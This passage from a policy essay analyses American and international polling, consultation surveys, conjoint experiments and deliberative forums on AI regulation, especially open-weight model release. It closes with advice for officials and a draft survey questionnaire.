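In most of these examples, wording changed the size of a majority but left the same side ahead. More people were negative than positive about AI in all five of Roser's surveys, majorities wanted a slower pace in all five polls that asked about it, and oversight had more support under all eight of AIPI's wordings. The Chamber's poll on SB 1047 is the clearest exception. Support for a ban on more powerful AI also changed from a majority to a minority, but in that case respondents were offered a different choice.

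Poll results on general views of AI were also once easier to reverse. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that 9 percent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41 percent expected more harm. When Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, asked a similar question that April, 48 percent expected more good and 31 percent more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile, and Rethink Priorities let people choose from more degrees of good and harm. Rethink Priorities warned that such questions might elicit "pseudo-opinions". By 2026 the public knew AI much better, and Roser's surveys all had the same side ahead. But those surveys all used probability samples, while Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents from an online pool, so better sampling may explain part of the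 agreement.

A simple calculation shows which majorities are most exposed. Suppose that *s* is the share on the leading side, *t* the share on the other side and *u* the share who are unsure. A one-sided question that won over everyone who was unsure would reverse the result if

*t* + *u* > *s*, or equivalently *u* > *s* − *t*.

| Leading view | Leading side | Other side | Unsure | Could the unsure reverse it? |
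|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch (AIPI, 2026) | 86% | 6% | 9% | No |
| Guardrails are better than a ban on more powerful AI (AIPI, 2026) | 66% | 21% | 13% | No |
| AI is advancing too quickly, not too slowly or at the right pace (Pew, 2026) | 63% | 21% | 16% | No |
| Data centers with guardrails are better than a ban on them (AIPI, 2026) | 47% | 38% | 15% | Yes |
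| Legislators should vote for SB 1047 (AIPI, July 2024) | 47% | 15% | 38% | Yes |
| Companies should not open-source powerful models (AIPI, 2023) | 47% | 23% | 30% | Yes |

When enough respondents are unsure, a poll result can reverse without anyone who took a side changing their mind. It can also reverse when few are unsure, because some people who take a side have no firm opinion either. Support for SB 1047 was 28 percent on the Chamber's question, while 47 percent had told AIPI that their legislators should vote for the bill. If the samples were comparable, the Chamber's wording must have drawn away some supporters as well as any unsure respondents it won over.

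Confusion is therefore a weak explanation for the broad attitudes in the puzzle. Polls with almost any reasonable wording find that most Americans are worried about AI and want it regulated, and people who know more about AI are not less worried. Confusion is a much stronger explanation for attitudes toward open release, which most people know mainly from the pollster's description, as was the case with SB 1047 in 2024. If the wording had swayed everyone who took no side in AIPI's 2023 poll, the result could have been either 53 percent in favor of open-sourcing powerful models or 77 percent against.

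## What people conclude after weighing arguments

Poll answers based on a sentence or two about open release may be a poor guide to what people would think if they knew more. Researchers use several methods to find people's considered opinions, the views they hold after hearing balanced information and arguments. In a public consultation survey, each respondent reads a briefing and the arguments for and against a policy before judging it. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public spends a day or more discussing a subject and questioning experts, and organisers survey them before and after. Citizens' assemblies are smaller and slower, with perhaps a hundred members who hear evidence over several weekends and write joint recommendations. Conjoint experiments give people much less information, but they force people to choose between whole policies whose features vary at random, which shows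 what trade-offs they will accept.

### Ten arguments about government tests

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the full questionnaire from a consultation survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (PPC). The PPC questioned 1,202 adults from online opt-in panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents read a briefing on AI's benefits and dangers, then a proposal to test any new AI program that would make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. The government or an independent body would run the tests, and a program that failed could not go into general use. Respondents then rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order.

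| For the tests | Convincing | Against the tests | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent harm, as it does with new drugs | 83% | Too much caution costs money and slows innovation | 60% |
| Companies cut corners to beat competitors to market | 84% | Industry can test its products faster than government | 64% |
| Untested programs have already done irreversible harm | 84% | Existing laws already hold companies liable | 62% |
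| Companies have used AI to harm customers for profit | 82% | Customers will leave companies that harm them | 59% |
| Many programs treat some groups unfairly | 77% | Officials would build their own bias into the tests | 69% |

In the end 79 percent favored the tests and 20 percent opposed them. Most people had found every opposing argument convincing. At least

69 + 79 − 100 = 48 percent

thought that the warning about biased officials was convincing and voted for the tests anyway. This is the ambivalence that Zaller and Feldman described, but here people had to settle it. They felt more strongly about one side, since on average 41 percent called a supporting argument "very convincing" and 21 percent said this of an opposing one.

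The survey cannot show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind, because PPC did not ask for a verdict before presenting them. Almost nobody declined to answer, so people without a settled view probably took a side. On a scale of acceptability, 70 percent rated the proposal above the midpoint, which the questionnaire labelled "just tolerable". At least 9 percent therefore favored tests they considered tolerable at best.

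Repeated surveys gave similar results. Support for the tests was 81 percent in March 2024 (Program for Public Consultation, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) and 78 percent in a national survey of 2,509 adults in February 2026. Support for a treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision varied more, falling from 81 percent to 74 and then rising to 79.

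The 2026 figures come from *Common Ground 2026* (2026) by the Program for Public Consultation (PPC), which also covers 19,564 adults in 11 states and 28 congressional districts with competitive November elections. Between 27 May and 25 June, support for pre-use tests ranged from 71 to 85 percent across these places. In the national survey, 80 percent favored a new federal agency to oversee AI. But PPC chose policies that earlier surveys had found majorities of both parties supported, so the series could show that the agreement extended to contested districts but was unlikely to uncover disagreement. It is also unclear from the summary whether these respondents read arguments on both sides, as the 2025 sample did.

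None of the proposals dealt with open release, and people can consistently support pre-use tests whether they favor or oppose it. The tests would apply to programs that make decisions about people, so a bank could build its loan software on a downloaded model, but the software would still have to pass.

Another proposal would require companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained such programs. Seventy-four percent favored it, although 59 percent were convinced by the argument that disclosure to the government increases the risk of leaks, so at least 33 percent held both views. Publishing training data, as strict open source requires, would give everyone information that the proposal gives only to officials. Someone who worries about leaks but trusts a regulator with that information could reasonably support disclosure to the government and oppose publication.

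### One conjoint estimate, step by step

In a seven-country experiment run in December 2025 and published in July 2026, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people care more about the purpose of AI rules than about who writes them. Researchers could apply the same method to open release.

Respondents chose between two invented proposals and rated both. Each person did this nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a short and balanced introduction to each subject. With 14,239 respondents, that makes

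14,239 × 9 × 2 = 256,302 proposals.

A computer randomly assigned each proposal an aim (safety or innovation), an author (governments or firms) and a reach (national or international). To estimate the effect of the aim, an analyst compares how often people chose the proposals that favored safety with how often they chose those that favored innovation, about 128,000 of each. Random assignment gave both groups the same mix of authors and reach, so if people chose proposals from one group more often, the aim must be the reason.

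Respondents chose safety proposals about 56.3 percent of the time and innovation proposals about 43.7 percent. The difference of 12.5 points is called the average marginal component effect.

This understates how often safety won a direct contest. In many pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the respondent could not choose by it. There are 2³ = 8 possible proposals, and the survey never paired a proposal with itself. Of the seven possible opponents, four have the other aim. The margin in pairs where the aims differed was therefore

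12.5 ÷ (4/7) ≈ 22 points,

so safety won about 61 to 39. By the same calculation, governments beat firms as authors by about 52.5 to 47.5, and international rules beat national ones by about the same margin.

The table gives the original effects in percentage points. A dagger marks those small enough for chance to explain.

| | Safety instead of innovation | Firms instead of governments | International instead of national |
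|---|---|---|---|
| All seven countries | +12.5 | −2.9 | +2.9 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| China | +1.3† | −10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| India | +3.0† | −1.6† | +5.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0† | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4† |

Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than any others that AI requires regulation, yet they hardly preferred safety to innovation, so people can evidently want rules without favoring caution. Views on who should write the rules also varied by subject. People had no clear preference between governments and firms for workplace rules, and the preference for international rules was strongest for warfare.

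The effects add up, so Lundgren and Tallberg can predict how often people would choose each of the eight proposals. People would choose the most popular one, international safety rules written by governments, about 59 percent of the time. They would choose national rules written by firms to promote innovation about 41 percent of the time. They would choose even the least popular safety proposal 53 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the most popular innovation proposal.

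This also tests whether support for safety rules depends on who writes them. In the main analysis it did not, though a more detailed analysis found a small link of about 2 points. Even respondents who trusted technology companies slightly preferred that governments write the rules. Respondents who correctly answered three factual questions about AI put safety first about as often as everyone else.

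### What an average choice can hide

A conjoint effect doesn't show how many people hold a preference. Suppose that 40 percent of people always choose safety. The other 60 percent prefer innovation, but they look first at who writes the rules and then at how far the rules reach, and they consider a proposal's aim only if the two proposals match on both. Half of this group wants governments to write the rules and half wants firms to, and the group is also evenly divided over reach.

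In pairs with different aims, authors and reach both match a quarter of the time. The 60 percent then choose innovation. In the remaining three-quarters, they choose by author or reach and end up with the safety proposal half the time. Safety's overall share is

0.4 + 0.6 × (3/4 × 1/2) = 62.5 percent.

This is close to the real result, and the preferences about author and reach cancel out, as they nearly did in the experiment. Yet 60 percent of these people would choose innovation if everything else were equal. Real populations probably don't divide so neatly, and researchers can check how they do divide by counting how often each person chose safety over nine rounds. Without that count, "safety won 61 to 39" doesn't show that 61 percent of people prefer safety.

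Many respondents were also inattentive. One question contained an easily missed instruction to tick only radio and TikTok in a list of news sources, and 39 percent failed to follow it. Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed, so inattention probably weakened the measured preferences without reversing them. However, people who skim a questionnaire are not weighing arguments, and conjoint choices show priorities more than considered opinions.

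### Talking it over

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the late 1980s, and organisers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to the website Democracy Technologies. Meta ran the largest deliberative poll on AI with Stanford University in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing the principles that should govern AI chatbots. Participants met in small groups by video, using software that managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet participants to speak. They considered 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against, and agreed on questions to put to panels of experts with competing views.

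Participants became more optimistic about AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50 to 54 percent in the United States, from 56 to 61 in Germany, from 66 to 75 in Spain and from 78 to 82 in Brazil. Agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points in both Spain and the United States. Other views hardly changed. For example, Americans' agreement that chatbots will cost students the ability to think critically fell by less than a point. Chang and colleagues consider the unchanged opinions noteworthy too, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments.

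News events or simply taking a survey twice can also change people's answers. The organisers therefore surveyed a control group of 1,108 people twice without inviting them to deliberate. The effect of deliberation is the participants' change minus the control group's change. If the American control group had become 2 points more optimistic, only about 2.6 of the participants' 4.6 points would be due to deliberation.

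The participants may not be typical of the public, and subtracting the control group's change does not correct for that. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its volunteer panels. A third were interested in taking part, and about 9 percent of those interviewed deliberated. The results were weighted by age, gender, education and, in the United States, race, and Chang and colleagues say that they apply to each country's general population. There is reason to doubt this, because about 60 percent of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, while Pew found in February 2026, more than two years later, that only about half of American adults used chatbots. People who spend a weekend discussing AI are probably more interested in it than others of the same age and education.

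Deliberation usually brought users and non-users closer together, with each group moving toward the other. Non-users were generally more cautious at the start, for instance about letting chatbots be offensive. If the same happened with open release, some of the disagreement about it would come from unfamiliarity with AI, and the rest from values or expectations that a weekend of discussion does not change.

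Assemblies have considered AI on a smaller scale. Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* describes one in which randomly selected Americans from 21 states heard from eight computer scientists and ethicists by video. Members recognised trade-offs in uses of AI such as medical diagnosis. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that such bodies are exceptionally well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, which doesn't usually require members to diagnose an urgent technical problem. On open release, experts could estimate how much a published model would help criminals, and an assembly could decide how much of that risk to accept in return for more competition.

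### The missing deliberation on openness

Open release does not appear to have been a topic in any published deliberation with a sample of the public. Meta's forum was an obvious place to discuss it, since Meta was the best-known American publisher of open weights. In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, called the forum consistent with the company's "open collaboration approach to sharing AI models". But participants never discussed that approach. Chang and colleagues group the 38 proposals under 12 questions, such as whether chatbots should be humanlike and whether people should use them for romantic relationships, and none of the questions is about who may download a model.

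Later forums turned to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers an October 2024 event on the subject. *Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents* (2026) describes a later forum that Meta, Microsoft and other companies joined, with 503 people from the United States and India. NTIA invited public comments on open weights before its 2024 report, but people who volunteer comments on a technical inquiry are not a representative sample of the public.

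No published study appears to have tested whether people trust AI products more when they are labeled "open source." In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer showed people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label rating their trustworthiness. A similar experiment could label half the products "open source" and compare how much people trusted each group.

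*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,198 people read about tax, welfare and bail decisions. The descriptions varied randomly in whether a human or an AI system was involved, and whether they raised issues such as dependency on the system or people's ability to contest its decisions. Across all versions, 49 percent of answers favored less use of AI by the government and 19 percent favored more. A similar experiment on open release would keep the AI system the same and vary whether a company, a government agency or anyone with a copy could run it.

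A conjoint experiment would be more informative if its proposals varied at random in whether the developer publishes the weights and whether an independent agency inspects the model first. If people accept publication only after inspection, publishing the weights should lower support for proposals without an inspection and raise it for proposals with one. Judging by the American results in the seven-country experiment, about 2,000 Americans would be enough to estimate each main effect with a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points, though the estimated difference between two effects would be less precise.

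A deliberative poll could test whether confusion explains the public's apparent inconsistency. If it does, people's views on release should change a lot over the weekend of discussion and hold steady when organisers ask again some months later. Disagreements that remain after the discussion would more likely come from different fears or from distrust.

### Who chooses the arguments

Whoever runs a consultation chooses the subject, the proposals and the arguments, and each of these choices can steer the result. Weak arguments are especially hard to detect, because a badly written case for one side can produce the same figures as a good case that failed to persuade. In PPC's survey, the supporting arguments cited people who had lost their homes after false accusations of fraud and patients whom insurers had wrongly refused to cover. The opposing arguments mostly made general points about markets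 and bureaucracy. That difference may reflect the actual debate, or it may partly explain the 79 percent.

The usual reply to concerns about biased materials is that both sides can vet them. PPC had experts from each side check that the briefing was accurate and that the arguments were the strongest available. For the forum that Chang and colleagues analyzed, an advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts. In polls on California's SB 1047, supporters led by almost the same margin whether AIPI wrote both sides' arguments alone or with a critic's help. Opponents led when the Chamber of Commerce used one-sided wording. In this case, presenting both sides mattered far more than having an opponent check the text.

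Reviewers who vet the arguments can strengthen weak ones, but they rarely decide which proposals people will discuss. This matters most when a company sponsors the discussion. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) attributes much of the recent work on public participation in generative AI to a funding call by OpenAI. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents its forum as a complement to advice from experts and others, which leaves the company to decide what to do with the results. People can help settle how a company's chatbot behaves without being asked whether the company should control it.

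The debate over open release also has more than two sides. Closed-model companies, publishers of open weights, officials who want American open models to beat Chinese ones, and people who want no one to build more powerful AI would each write a different briefing. If only Nvidia and Anthropic vetted the materials, they might agree on a text that left out the option of not building more powerful AI. Participants can fill some of these gaps. At Meta's forum, they wrote the questions for the experts, so they could raise arguments the briefing had left out, but the organisers had already fixed the list of proposals.

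Researchers can also measure how much the choice of arguments affects people's conclusions. Each camp would write several arguments of equal length, and each respondent would see a random selection. Researchers could then estimate each argument's effect, as conjoint experiments do for each feature. If support for open release stayed near 40 percent whichever arguments people read, the organisers' choice would matter little. If it ranged from 25 to 60 percent, the result of any single consultation would depend on which arguments its briefing included, even if both sides had carefully vetted it.

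## How policymakers should read this evidence

An official deciding on open release will usually see one or two poll numbers in a briefing note, without the questionnaire or the arguments respondents heard. The official can learn a good deal from those numbers about what people value and whom they trust, but much less about what the rule should be.

### What opinion data can be evidence of

According to GovAI, research on public opinion about AI can explain attitudes and behaviour, monitor AI's effects, and give the people AI affects a voice in its development. Monitoring gets little attention in the debate over open release. An annual survey could track how many people say they have lost money to voice-cloning scams, although it could not show whether the scammers used open models.

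Polls are strongest on values and priorities, because no expert knows better than the public what the public wants. In March 2026, 58 percent of Americans wanted the government to put help for workers who lose their jobs to AI ahead of outcompeting the world in AI, and 20 percent wanted the reverse, according to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*. Blue Rose, which tests how much political videos raise support for Democrats, described the less popular option as letting companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Neutral wording would probably narrow the gap, but even if the 22 percent who were unsure had all chosen that option, it would have trailed 42 to 58.

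Polls also directly measure whether people trust AI companies, though not whether the companies deserve that trust. Officials need to know how much people trust them because a safety scheme that relies on a distrusted company's word will reassure few people, even if the company is honest.

Willingness to accept tradeoffs is harder to measure. The survey question has to name the tradeoff. Fathom's did, and support for international cooperation fell once it meant ceding American control. Respondents also have to understand what they would be giving up. Most people will accept "slower development" in a survey because few can say what they would lose by it.

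Polls are weakest on technical rules. Suppose a draft rule forbids companies to publish any model above a certain level of ability. A sensible level depends on two quantities, the added chance of a serious attack that people would accept in return for the benefits of open release (call it *t*) and the chance that publishing a particular model would really add (call it *p*). The rule should allow publication when

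*p* < *t*.

If people would accept an added risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, they should favor publishing a model that adds 1 in 10,000 and oppose publishing one that adds 1 in 100. The same values lead to opposite decisions because the models add different amounts of risk. Surveys and assemblies can help to estimate how much risk people would accept, but only people who test models can estimate how much risk a model adds. To say in a poll where the cutoff for publishing models should be, respondents have to estimate both. If experts' estimates of the added risk run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, more testing would help policymakers more than another poll.

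### Following opinion or using judgement

Political theorists distinguish delegates, who do what their constituents want, from trustees, who do what they think is best for them. The case for acting as a delegate on AI is that the public will live with the results, while officials hear far more from companies than from ordinary voters. Voters like the idea of having a say. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a September poll in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future.

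The best objection is that the public may have no settled opinion on open release, so whoever writes the poll question also decides what the delegate is told to do. Even on a broader subject, Blue Rose found 18 percent of Americans optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 44 percent optimistic about its future development, while the share of pessimists was 39 and 41 percent. A delegate would conclude from the first result alone that pessimists outnumbered optimists about two to one, and from the second that the country was about evenly divided. Alex Bores, a New York politician whose new organisation commissioned the September poll, said that "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs", as Gioino (2026) reported in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*.

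Policymakers who see themselves as trustees can cite Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgement and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. The argument fits open release well, because the subject is technical, most people have had no reason to study it, and a mistaken decision to release a model cannot be undone.

But Burke assumed that the representative's judgement was worth having. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and again in 2023. Fifty-two percent felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30 percent felt adequately informed. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent between the two surveys, a period that included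 the launch of ChatGPT. Members of Congress have more staff, and officials have had three more years to learn, so the people who will decide on open release may be better informed than these officials were.

A better-informed trustee would still face the strongest objection, which is that expertise about models gives no one special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. An official can meet both objections by taking *t* from the public, as far as it can be measured, and *p* from people who test models. But a trustee can always claim that a rule serves what voters "really" want. Officials can guard against this by saying in advance what would change their minds. For example, they could promise to revisit a ban on publication if an informed sample of the public supported publishing models that had passed independent tests.

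### How much voters care

An official also needs to know how much people care about the issue, since weak and strong preferences look the same in a percentage. In early 2026, Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although AI had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other issue.

Later surveys measured salience differently. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026) covers an April survey that asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) covers a July survey that asked a probability panel, in an open-ended question, which one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. An AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults in October asked which issues mattered to people's votes and what the next Congress should do. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter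 Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on the first question, and *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports on the second.

| 2026 | Source | Measure | AI | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Blue Rose Research | Rank by importance | 29th of 39 | – |
| April | Punchbowl News | Staff who put it among voters' top three issues | 6% | Cost of living, 93% |
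| July | Daniller and colleagues | Registered voters who named it as the one issue to discuss | Under 4% | Economy, 29% |
| September | Gold | Rank among issues registered voters care about | Last of 13 | – |
| October | EconoTimes | One of the most important issues for the respondent's vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| October | Sanders and Catalini | Registered voters who want it to be a high priority for Congress | About 40% (new AI laws) | Cost of living, about 80% |

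The October figures look much higher because respondents could call any number of issues important. The five issues that EconoTimes lists drew 85, 84, 69, 64 and 35 percent, so the average respondent chose more than three of them. Many people consider AI important, but very few rank it first. On election day, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the top issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, leaving roughly 3 in 10 for everything else, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which the top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.

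No survey in the table asked about open release, which presumably matters to fewer people than AI as a whole. Suppose that as many as 4 percent of voters cared most about AI, that all of them voted only on open release, and that they split two to one against it. The opponents' candidate would gain

4 × (2/3 − 1/3) ≈ 1.3 points,

which could decide a very close race but few others. An official therefore has a fairly free hand for now. So do lobbyists, because companies that gain or lose from open release care about it a great deal more than most voters do.

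People can care about AI policy even when they rank other issues above it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. A candidate who opposed guardrails could lose some of these people's votes, even if prices mattered more to them. The salience of AI can also rise quickly, as Blue Rose's finding on the previous year shows.

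The election also gave neither party a mandate on AI. In July, 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party's AI policies, the highest share among the 12 policy areas that Daniller and colleagues covered. Republicans had a small edge on handling AI in a New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac's analyst said that independents were siding with Democrats on AI.

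Opposition to data centers is also poor evidence about attitudes toward open release. Quinnipiac found that 72 percent opposed an AI data center in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported large majorities against them in its exit polls. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Publishing a model's weights does not put a building in anyone's community, and training a closed model may require just as large a data center.

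### Matching the response to the cause

Poll results that seem to conflict call for different responses, depending on whether the cause is confusion, different dangers or distrust.

| Explanation | Pattern that would reveal it | Mistake of ignoring it | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | Answers shift with small changes in wording, many people choose "not sure" when they can, and views settle after a briefing | Treating one percentage as an instruction, then losing support when people learn what the rule does | Inform people and ask again |
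| Different dangers | Among equally worried people, those who fear misuse oppose open release more than those who fear concentrated power | Writing one rule for every danger, such as a ban that hinders terrorists and entrenches the largest companies | Write separate rules for separate harms |
| Distrust | Support for outside control rises as trust in companies falls, for open and closed models alike | Relying on the companies' own promises, whichever kind of model they sell | Set up independent oversight |

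An official should first check whether people understand what open model release is, because if they don't, their answers about dangers and trust are weak evidence of their views on release. Checking takes a survey and a few months, while acting on the wrong explanation can waste much more time and money. If people are confused, an official who sees only distrust might set up an inspectorate and leave the public no clearer about what it inspects. If people fear different dangers, more information could even widen the disagreement, because each side would better understand what it stands to lose.

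All three explanations may hold for different people. In that case, independent tests before publication are a reasonable interim rule. They leave both options open while people learn more, catch some dangerous models, and do not rely on a company's word. But they do not reduce concentrated power and could worsen it if only rich companies can afford them, so a government that chose this rule would also need to pay for tests or exempt weaker models. Waiting is easier to reverse than publishing, which favors caution, but it has a downside if users turn to Chinese models in the meantime.

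### Reading "voters oppose open-source AI two to one"

Suppose an official deciding on a model release rule reads in a briefing note that 47 percent of respondents in AIPI's September 2023 poll opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23 percent supported it. The official can check this claim in eight steps.

1. The sponsor campaigns for stricter AI policy. YouGov did the interviewing, so the official should be more suspicious of the question than of the count.
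2. The poll is more than three years old. Models and opinions of AI companies have changed since, so the claim belongs in the past tense.
3. The sample was 1,118 American voters from a volunteer panel. Its flaws are unlikely to explain a 24-point gap, but it says nothing about people in other countries.
4. The wording was simplified, and AIPI's press release does not quote it. It did concern *powerful* models, so the result gives no support to a rule that covers every small model a student might publish.
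5. The reported alternatives were support and opposition. A voter who opposed publishing an untested model might have accepted publication after an independent test.
6. Thirty percent took neither side, so "two to one" describes only those who did. Supporters would still have needed to win nine in ten of the undecided to draw level.
7. The press release gives no measure of salience, and later surveys rank AI as a whole low.
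8. Other AIPI polls point the same way, including the 2024 choice between secure and less secure models. They share a sponsor, so they are not independent confirmation. CGTN's 90 percent for openness came from volunteers and cannot refute them.

The strongest claim these checks support is that more American voters opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models than supported it in September 2023, by 47 to 23 percent, but three in ten took neither side and no independent pollster appears to have repeated the question.

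This evidence gives officials some reason to be cautious about the most powerful models, but it gives no reason to restrict the rest and cannot justify a ban. Questions that did not mention openness provide better evidence for a rule. In a Quinnipiac poll, for example, 86 percent of respondents wanted independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Officials could therefore require independent tests before a company publishes its most powerful models and leave weaker ones alone. Voters have not asked for exactly that, but it fits what they have told several pollsters.

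### Reading "voters want Big Tech's power broken"

There is firmer evidence that people think large technology companies have too much power than that they support a particular remedy. In both YouGov's July 2026 survey and Vanderbilt's 2023 survey, more than 70 percent of respondents thought these companies had too much power, either in general or over AI. Two-thirds of YouGov's respondents also supported using existing antitrust laws.

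Saying that the public wants large technology companies' power "broken" goes further than the questions NetChoice and YouGov asked. Few of the likely voters in NetChoice's poll considered breaking up large companies a top priority, and neither poll's reported results mention publishing model weights. Officials can fairly say that most Americans think large technology companies have too much power and support enforcing existing antitrust law against them, but that few consider breaking them up a top priority. Anyone who uses these figures to argue for open release also needs evidence that the public sees it as a remedy for that power.

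### Which proposals the polls bear on

The polls bear most directly on government power to stop dangerous models, which three bills before Congress in early December would grant. In June, 81 percent of Verasight's respondents supported letting the federal government block an AI system found to pose a risk. This is stronger evidence of support for a blocking power than for a rule requiring approval of every advanced model before release. An approval rule would make companies wait for the government to be satisfied, even if it had found no danger. Demand Progress came closer to asking about approval when it found that 86 percent wanted developers to meet minimum national standards before release, but its question did not specify who would check.

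Whether such bills cover open weights depends on how they define release. A law that defined release as offering a service to customers could let a company publish a model's weights without any review. Officials should look for wording that explicitly mentions publishing weights.

None of the polls on safety testing asked whether open-weight models should be exempt, as they reportedly would be under the White House's voluntary testing scheme, so the polls provide no evidence that respondents wanted this exemption. The independent audits promised in September's White House accord suit a public that distrusts the companies. Auditors could examine how a signatory such as Meta decides to publish a model, but not what other people do with it afterwards.

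Polls provide much less evidence on the bills to promote American open models and to keep Chinese ones out of federal agencies, because most of the relevant questions were about chip sales.

### A questionnaire on open release

GovAI's review drew on about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies but found a lack of high-quality studies that track opinion over time. A survey on open release should therefore use wording that a pollster can repeat exactly, and ask the same people again after six months. About 4,000 adults from a probability panel would be enough to compare people who fear misuse with people who fear concentrated power. Supporters and opponents of open release should review the survey text, and the pollster should publish it in full with the results.

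Questions 3, 4 and 6 test for confusion, questions 10 and 11 for different dangers, and questions 12 to 15 for distrust. Every closed question includes a "not sure" option. Respondents see the answer options in random order, except for rating scales and "not sure". A randomly chosen half of respondents answer questions 10 and 11 before question 5, which shows whether thinking about a danger changes people's views on release.

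1. What one issue would you most like the government to deal with in the next year? (Answer in your own words.)
2. What comes to mind, good or bad, when you think about artificial intelligence, or AI? (Answer in your own words.)
3. Which of these have you heard of? (AI chatbots; open-weight AI models; ring-weight AI models, which do not exist; none of these; not sure.)
4. Which of these best describes an open-weight AI model? (A model that anyone can use free on a company's website; a model that anyone can download, run and change; a model whose maker publishes its safety tests; a model that the government has approved; not sure.)

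Everyone then reads the following text, and a random half read about published models first:

Some companies keep their AI models on their own computers and let people use them over the internet. These companies can block people who misuse a model, repair or withdraw it, raise its price, or cut off any customer. Other companies publish their models for anyone to download. People can run these models on their own computers without the company's permission, and outside experts can examine them. Nobody can take a published model back, and users can remove its safety features.

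5. Do you support or oppose allowing companies to publish their most powerful AI models for anyone to download? (Strongly support; somewhat support; somewhat oppose; strongly oppose; not sure.)
6. What do you think would happen if a company did this? (Answer in your own words.)
7. What about models that are a year behind the most powerful ones? Do you support or oppose allowing companies to publish those? (Same options as question 5.)
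8. For a random half: Suppose an independent agency tested every powerful model and could stop a company from publishing it. For the other half: Suppose each company decided for itself whether its models were safe to publish. For everyone: Would you then support or oppose allowing companies to publish their most powerful models? (Same options as question 5.)
9. Which of these would you prefer for the most powerful AI models, and which would be your second choice? (Companies keep them and decide how people use them; companies keep them and an independent agency inspects them; companies publish them without inspection; companies publish them after an independent agency has inspected them; nobody builds models more powerful than today's; not sure.)
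10. Which of these worries you most? (Criminals or terrorists using AI; AI acting against the wishes of the people in charge of it; a few companies having too much power; governments having too much power; people losing their jobs; people losing their privacy; none of these; not sure.)
11. If companies published their most powerful models, would the danger you chose become more likely, become less likely or stay about the same? (Or not sure.)
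12. How much do you trust AI companies to tell the truth about the dangers of their models? (A lot; some; not much; not at all; not sure.)
13. How much do you trust AI companies to keep control of the models they build? (Same options as question 12.)
14. Do AI companies have too much power, too little power or about the right amount? (Or not sure.)
15. How much do you trust each of these to make fair rules for AI: the federal government, your state government, and an independent scientific agency? (Same options as question 12 for each.)
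16. Suppose that publishing the most powerful models would save the average AI user $20 a month, but would add a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious attack on the United States each year. Would you support or oppose it? (Same options as question 5. Other random groups see 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100.)
17. Compared with the issue you named at the start, how important to you is the question of who can download powerful AI models? (More important; about as important; less important; not important at all; not sure.)
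18. Suppose a candidate for Congress agreed with you on most issues but disagreed with you about publishing powerful AI models. Would you still vote for that candidate? (Yes; no; not sure.)
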